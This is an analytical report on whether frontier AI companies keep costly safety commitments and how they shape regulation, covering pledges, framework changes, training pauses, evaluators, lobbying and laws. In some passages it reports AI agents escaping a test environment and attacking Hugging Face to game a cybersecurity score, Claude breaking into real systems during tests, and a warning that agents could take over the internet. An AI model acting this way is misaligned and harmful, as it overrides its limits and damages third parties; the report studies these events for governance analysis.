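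If research and development took $4 billion of Anthropic's $5.6 billion compute bill for the second quarter, 6% of that $4 billion would be $240 million a quarter. That is a large sum but a small share, and neither figure shows whether it is enough.

The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public and makes the model easier to sell to a bank, so a company could classify that work as safety or as commercial work. Compute is also a poor measure of work that needs many researchers and few chips. The institute's survey asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and the only number in the published answers was Z.ai's "10+".

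To compare Anthropic with its rivals, researchers would need all the companies to publish the same spending figure, defined the same way. Even then, the comparison would show only which company spends the most, and all of them might be spending too little.

An economist would ask whether another dollar of safety work prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose an extra $100 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 100,000, and the disaster would cost the world $20 trillion, including $1.5 trillion for the company's owners. The extra work would prevent $200 million of expected losses a year, but only $15 million of that would be the owners' losses. The public would want the company to spend the money, but a company that counted only its owners' losses would refuse. This conclusion depends on the one-in-100,000 figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

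Researchers can more easily find out whether a company cuts back on safety when resources are short. Anthropic, for example, was short of compute in the third quarter of 2026. If safety's share of research compute fell in those months while the share for new models rose, that would suggest the company put safety second, although safety researchers might have had fewer experiments ready to run. If safety's share held steady, the company gave up valuable capacity to maintain it.

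Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities from one week's figure, but they could with a monthly series. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such measurements. The evaluators could also check which compute requests managers turned down, and whether a safety finding had ever delayed a release. A safety team with 2% of the compute and the power to stop a launch may protect the public better than one with 10% and no such power.

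## Do companies keep safety commitments that cost them something?

A sacrifice for safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than a pledge, because a company that cared less about safety might not have made it. Suppose half of all companies put safety first. If 95% of each half publish a safety pledge, the chance that a company with a pledge puts safety first is still 50%. If 60% of safety-first companies would delay a model for testing, but only 10% of the others would, a delay raises that chance to 86%. A delay is weaker evidence when the company has another reason for it, such as an embarrassing accident. If 90% of safety-first companies and 60% of the others would delay after an accident, a delay raises the chance only to 60%.

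### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to let outsiders test their models, to protect model weights from theft and to report what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

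Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers, so a zero could mean poor security or sensible secrecy.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. A safety framework sets out which safeguards a company's models need as they become more dangerous. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Keeping that promise could be very expensive.

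Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the resulting frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had broken its promise to stop. The grades measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its own rules.

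Some failures were easier to see. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said an experimental release did not yet require a report, although anyone could already use the model.

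OpenAI made an unusually expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superhuman AI over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI could still have provided the computing power later, but dissolving the team made that unlikely.

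More recent evidence is also mixed. Z.ai signed the Seoul promises under its earlier name, Zhipu, but still had no framework in June 2026. Anthropic has published regular risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked part of one against private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

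The disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public report, Anthropic said the speedup was less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When a company sets its own threshold and measures how close it is, a small choice of method can determine whether it has met its commitment.

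### How the safety frameworks changed

| Company | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, some with outside review (2026) | Narrower protection against theft by insiders (2025); no more general promise to stop training if safeguards fall behind (2026) |
| OpenAI | Stricter controls during training and internal use (2026) | Persuasion no longer a tracked catastrophic risk (2025) |
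| Google DeepMind | Rules on deceptive models and harmful manipulation (2025) | Some safeguards conditional on what the rest of the industry does (2025) |

Anthropic made the most important change. In its first framework, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It dropped this general promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to delay, but only if the company believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and it need not delay if it decides it is behind.

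OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework because it would handle the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. In August 2026 it began rewriting the framework again because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman had acknowledged that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In November OpenAI published safeguards for models at the stages of research, use by staff and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

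All three companies have at some point reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival lacks them. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any case where another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the world's risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, since those measures would achieve little unless widespread.

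In April 2025, OpenAI also said it could change its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound when one unprotected model is enough to create the whole danger. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot's refusal prevents little. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because each carelessly trained model adds a new chance that something will go wrong. The clauses also allow several companies to loosen their rules because one competitor is reckless.

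### From a staff letter to a training delay

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered to slow down by itself when they commented on the pace of AI development in early June 2026. On 3 June OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development. It argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because it would change only who was in front, as Dawn reported.

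Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the call for a pause came only days after the company reportedly filed for a stock-market listing. The timing is consistent with a publicity campaign, but also with a response to Anthropic's recent measurements of how much of its own code AI was writing.

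Then an accident changed the discussion. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The agents were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test.

That month 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon move too fast for anyone to control the results, while each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs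 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, and signing did not commit any company to do so now.

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks. Axios reported Anthropic's response that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. But when Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes these cases alongside OpenAI's.

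In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused developers of gambling with people's lives. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

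Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but accepting them does not itself slow development.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call to slow down, but only Altman's reply included a commitment. Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk posted only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption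 from competition rules before acting, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

President Trump pushed back against calls for a slowdown, and his administration did not want to lose its lead over China, ABC News reported on 16 September. Two weeks later he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Early in December the White House announced that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Trump's response therefore moved the companies towards more checking without limiting how fast they develop AI.

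On 5 November, METR released an assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with proposals for shared safety standards and for changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

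| Company | Response in September | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei wrote the essay | Admitted evaluators; postponed a training run; began a 14-day wait before new models help with research |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and promised evaluators | Paused training twice; cut off internet access during training; chose four groups of evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supported the direction, not yet the details | Google accepted the White House deadlines |
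| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk agreed | Accepted the White House deadlines |
| Meta | No prominent reply from its chief executive | Accepted the White House deadlines |

### What did the restraint cost?

OpenAI's two pauses are the most visible restraint on record, and accidents forced both. The first lasted two weeks and the second ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has not said how much it lost, but it kept selling its existing models, so the loss was probably mostly time. The changes that followed may be a greater burden. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI also kept its largest training run and much other work on hold until it had moved them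 to safer systems.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop. Its engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until the July audit, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The second pause is somewhat better evidence of caution than the first, because OpenAI stopped running all its most capable models after one agent found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, which was far less serious than attacking another company. But OpenAI was also under close scrutiny, and Altman was addressing the United Nations Security Council that same week.

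Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone uses or tests it. OpenAI has now used its power twice. In October it also decided to cut its frontier models off from the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The September escape showed why the August improvements had not been enough.

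OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing, a delay that Altman attributed to safety concerns, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The company has been spending far more than it earns, yet it gave up, for now, the chance to raise tens of billions of dollars, though no law required it to. But the delay could also have been good business, because the months after the Hugging Face attack were a bad time to ask the public for money and investors might have offered a lower price. Anthropic, which was calling just as loudly for the industry to slow down, went ahead with its own listing in November.

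Withheld models are clearer evidence because companies sometimes held them back before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. No law, scandal or accident had forced Anthropic to wait, and it lost the chance to be first. But the example is old, and Anthropic did not yet have enormous compute contracts to pay for. OpenAI also spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 after it finished training the model in August 2022, when no rival had anything as good.

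Google also kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public, partly because it feared for its reputation, but it became less cautious and moved quickly after ChatGPT's success. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing products.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which was very good at finding security flaws, to selected partners who could use it to repair important software. Anthropic lost sales to everyone else, but the restriction also brought valuable publicity, and a company short of computing power gives up less by turning customers away. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released some models first to selected partners, so this may be becoming an ordinary way to launch a product.

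Anthropic's postponed training run could be the costliest of its recent steps. At the third quarter's growth rate of 45%, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about 16%, or $2.7 billion a quarter on sales of $17 billion. This is an upper limit, because existing models would keep attracting customers and Anthropic could use the freed chips for other work. Outsiders cannot check whether the run would otherwise have been ready to start. The company announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors could punish it for slowing down but had already handed over their money.

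The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Older models can continue the work. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, Anthropic loses about a day and a half of progress. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), so the company's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one he recommends for everyone.

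The embarrassment that embedded evaluators can cause a developer is a bigger burden than their cost. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Accenture's independence is doubtful, since it earns money by helping businesses use AI and formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025.

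METR is more independent. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff work at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic took a real risk by letting METR in. Within three weeks of the announcement of this arrangement, METR had contradicted part of the company's reassuring account of its own progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Withholding it protects the public from a faster race and Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that also let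 it remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a model.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers or trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes trying to start one by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is plausible, because top researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But Amodei is praising his own strategy, and only the rivals know why they changed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), adds that candidates might name whichever practice they think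 Anthropic wants to hear about.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before any law required one. Governments still had some influence, since Britain had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Many later frameworks appeared around the February 2025 deadline agreed in Seoul, which explains their timing better than recruitment does.

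Companies now also share some safety practices because the law requires them, not because one company copied another. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and the European Union has similar rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of the models and risks it covers from both.

The evaluators are a better example of imitation, because Altman matched Amodei's promise one day later, more than two weeks before the White House accord. That was too soon for recruiters to have reported trouble hiring, so competition for public trust probably mattered more. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after an attack on another company. Influence has also run from OpenAI to Amodei. In a footnote to his November essay, he noted that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of internal training and use that summer, as 凤凰网 reported.

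Weaker rules can spread in the same way. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their broad clauses about less careful rivals within about six months of one another. They may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion under competitive pressure. The most expensive promise fared worst. Anthropic's general commitment to stop training stayed in place for more than two years, until the company dropped it because competitors would keep training. By Anthropic's own account, its example had not been enough to make stopping alone worthwhile.

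Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit of rivals copying its safety practices doesn't justify encouraging them to match its pace. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether the public is safer as a result.

Customers may not reward restraint either. Many of the replies to the November announcements were hostile, and one user hoped Google would crush both companies, according to 凤凰网. But people who post angry comments may not be typical customers, and businesses may value caution more than people on social media do. Anthropic's 14-day wait will allow a better test of the race to the top, because no law yet requires it, it is cheap enough for rivals to copy, and job candidates can easily ask a rival why it doesn't have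 one.

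## How do the companies influence the rules that bind them?

A company can drop a voluntary commitment that becomes too expensive, but it has to obey the law, so it has good reason to influence a law before it passes. Some of this influence helps the public, because developers know things about their models that legislators don't. But developers also choose which facts to share and which rules to suggest.

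### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet legislators, their staff and officials to argue for or against particular rules, and they often supply the wording. American companies must report every quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying, who lobbied for them and on which bills or subjects. They don't have to reveal which side they took, so a company that lists a bill may have tried to strengthen it or defeat it.

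| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | January to June |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | January to June |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June |
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |

Anthropic's half-year lobbying spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the third quarter, Meta spent more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more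 than a year earlier.

These sums are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent about two cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of revenue in the first half of the year. All organisations reported a total of $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Adding companies' reports to those of outside lobbying firms can count money twice, because a company's figure should already include the fees it paid those firms.

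Federal lobbying reports leave out lobbying of state governments and the European Union, as well as most campaigns aimed at the public. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about eleven times what the company reported spending on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

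### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, while advocacy nonprofits usually don't have to name their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Nearly all the argument was between two networks.

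| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through the affiliated nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

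*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. Earle found that the group gave $3 million to a committee backing Bores. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors. But when Anthropic's money pays for the group's other work, it frees those donors' money for elections, so the condition limits the company's influence less than it seems to.

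Leading the Future's records also have gaps. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. The New York Times reported in February that Meta, which ran a separate operation, planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's early advertisements attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration authorities, not over AI. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. This race accounted for about two fifths of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent on primaries.

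Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so some of those Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

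A committee can make its record look better by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee whose methods the AI networks copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White (2026) also reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI committees together backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of their money came from crypto, so the figure is weak evidence about AI alone.

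Political spending may influence legislators even when it fails to win elections. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against a state assemblyman may hesitate to write a similar bill, and no record will show it. White argues that the crypto committees' power in Congress rests largely on this kind of fear, and that their defeats have weakened it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

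In the Bores race, the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost. That spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money" opposes regulation.

### Advisory posts, research grants and subpoenas

Governments ask company leaders for advice because few officials have built a frontier model. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia on a board that advised it on AI in critical infrastructure. The Trump White House later gave David Sacks, a venture capitalist, ethics waivers that let him direct AI policy while keeping some related investments. Membership lists, minutes and waivers rarely show whose advice changed a decision.

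Companies also pay for research and advocacy. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists contributed to a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. Such grants can support good work without dictating its results, but a researcher who hopes for another grant, or needs access to a company's unreleased models, has a reason to soften criticism of that company. Academic papers usually name their funders, which makes this influence easier to trace than that of a donation to a nonprofit.

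Legal pressure can make criticism expensive. In August 2025, while California was debating the bill SB 53, OpenAI served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on Encode, a small nonprofit that supported the bill. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said OpenAI had demanded private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and that Encode had filed a brief in the case. NBC News later found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't explain why it needed messages about a California bill. Subpoenas often stay private unless the recipient publishes or contests them, so outsiders can't easily count them.

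### How SB 53 became law

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have let California sue a developer for careless safety practices before any disaster happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing most penalties that applied before any harm occurred and dropping a planned state agency for frontier models. In August, Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

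华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) relays Amodei's own account of these events, which he gave in December 2026. He thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, so he sketched several alternative designs for it, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. By his account, Anthropic weakened the bill to save it. The strategy was reasonable, but neither the original bill nor the weaker one became law.

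Wiener tried again in 2025, expanding SB 53 in July to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had proposed similar federal rules two days earlier. But in June, an expert panel Newsom convened after the veto had also recommended more transparency, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic supplied the idea.

The July text also required yearly outside audits from 2030. The legislature removed the audits in September and limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, while trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had joined the European code of practice or a federal testing agreement. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept an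 equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate a year later, Anthropic earned that much in less than eight minutes. The law required few expensive changes from companies that, like Anthropic, already published a framework, so Anthropic's support for it is modest evidence of sincerity.

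### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and about 1,000 participants could comment on them. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies better access than everyone else.

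The list of dangers that companies must always assess became shorter during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third made assessing it optional. The final code, published in July 2025, names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still look for others, including threats to fundamental rights. The shorter list suited companies that wanted a narrower code, although some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on the largest dangers.

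Google had objected to compulsory outside testing. The final code kept the requirement but made exceptions, for instance if a model is as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Google signed anyway, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. It must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show compliance in some other way.

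Some of the changes in both California and Europe coincide with companies' objections. Neither text shows who persuaded officials to make the changes, because officials were also hearing from other governments, researchers and each other.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) describe its main terms.

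- Outside evaluators would assess frontier models and register with the Commerce Department, but they would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.
- The department could block a model only by going to a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
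- The law would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but not state laws on child safety.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that, unlike the draft, requires licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it on sale. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress.

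Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, but also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would rewrite the section on state laws because it wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended a demanding test for blocking models as protection against abuse, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz answered that the government needs to be able to stop a dangerous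 model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because the Commerce Department had forced its two best models off the market in June. That experience can explain why the draft protects developers, but it doesn't explain why the draft lacks standards for evaluators.

Amodei said on 7 December that he had never read the draft. He wrote that it translated Anthropic's policy framework into legislative text at the request of some congressional offices, and was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He took responsibility for two mistakes: making the text look like a complete bill and writing it to override state laws too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the staff had gone beyond their task. In October, however, a company spokesperson had called the contents "sensible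 policies we believe Congress should act on".

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In June, Amodei had proposed leaving the testing to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The version that reached congressional offices let evaluators certify themselves. The difference may have come from careless drafting, but the leak is the best available evidence of what Anthropic was offering legislators in private.

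### What counts as regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that bind it for its own benefit. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the industry changed the rule and that the change served the industry at the public's expense. A weak law isn't enough evidence, because legislators may have had good reasons for moderation.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the control of information. Seven said policymakers defer to people from prestigious companies. These counts don't measure how often each kind of influence changed a law.

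The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak AI rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Popular critics make nearly the opposite charge, that large companies want heavy regulation because small ones can't afford it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules in the first place. That description fits Anthropic's draft bill but fits SB 53 less well, since the state's own experts and a legislator did much of the work on that bill.

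### Do calls for regulation serve large companies?

Whether a rule shuts out small rivals depends heavily on the threshold at which it applies. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue, at the third quarter's rate, while a developer with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. If the rule covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, as the heaviest duties in SB 53 do, the smaller developer would be exempt and no covered company would spend more than 2%.

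| Rule | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|
| Audits for every developer | Small developers |
| Audits above a high revenue threshold | Large developers that now test the least |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Open-weight developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| Controls on chip exports | Chinese developers and American chipmakers |
| A compulsory wait before new models help with research | The developers closest to automating research |

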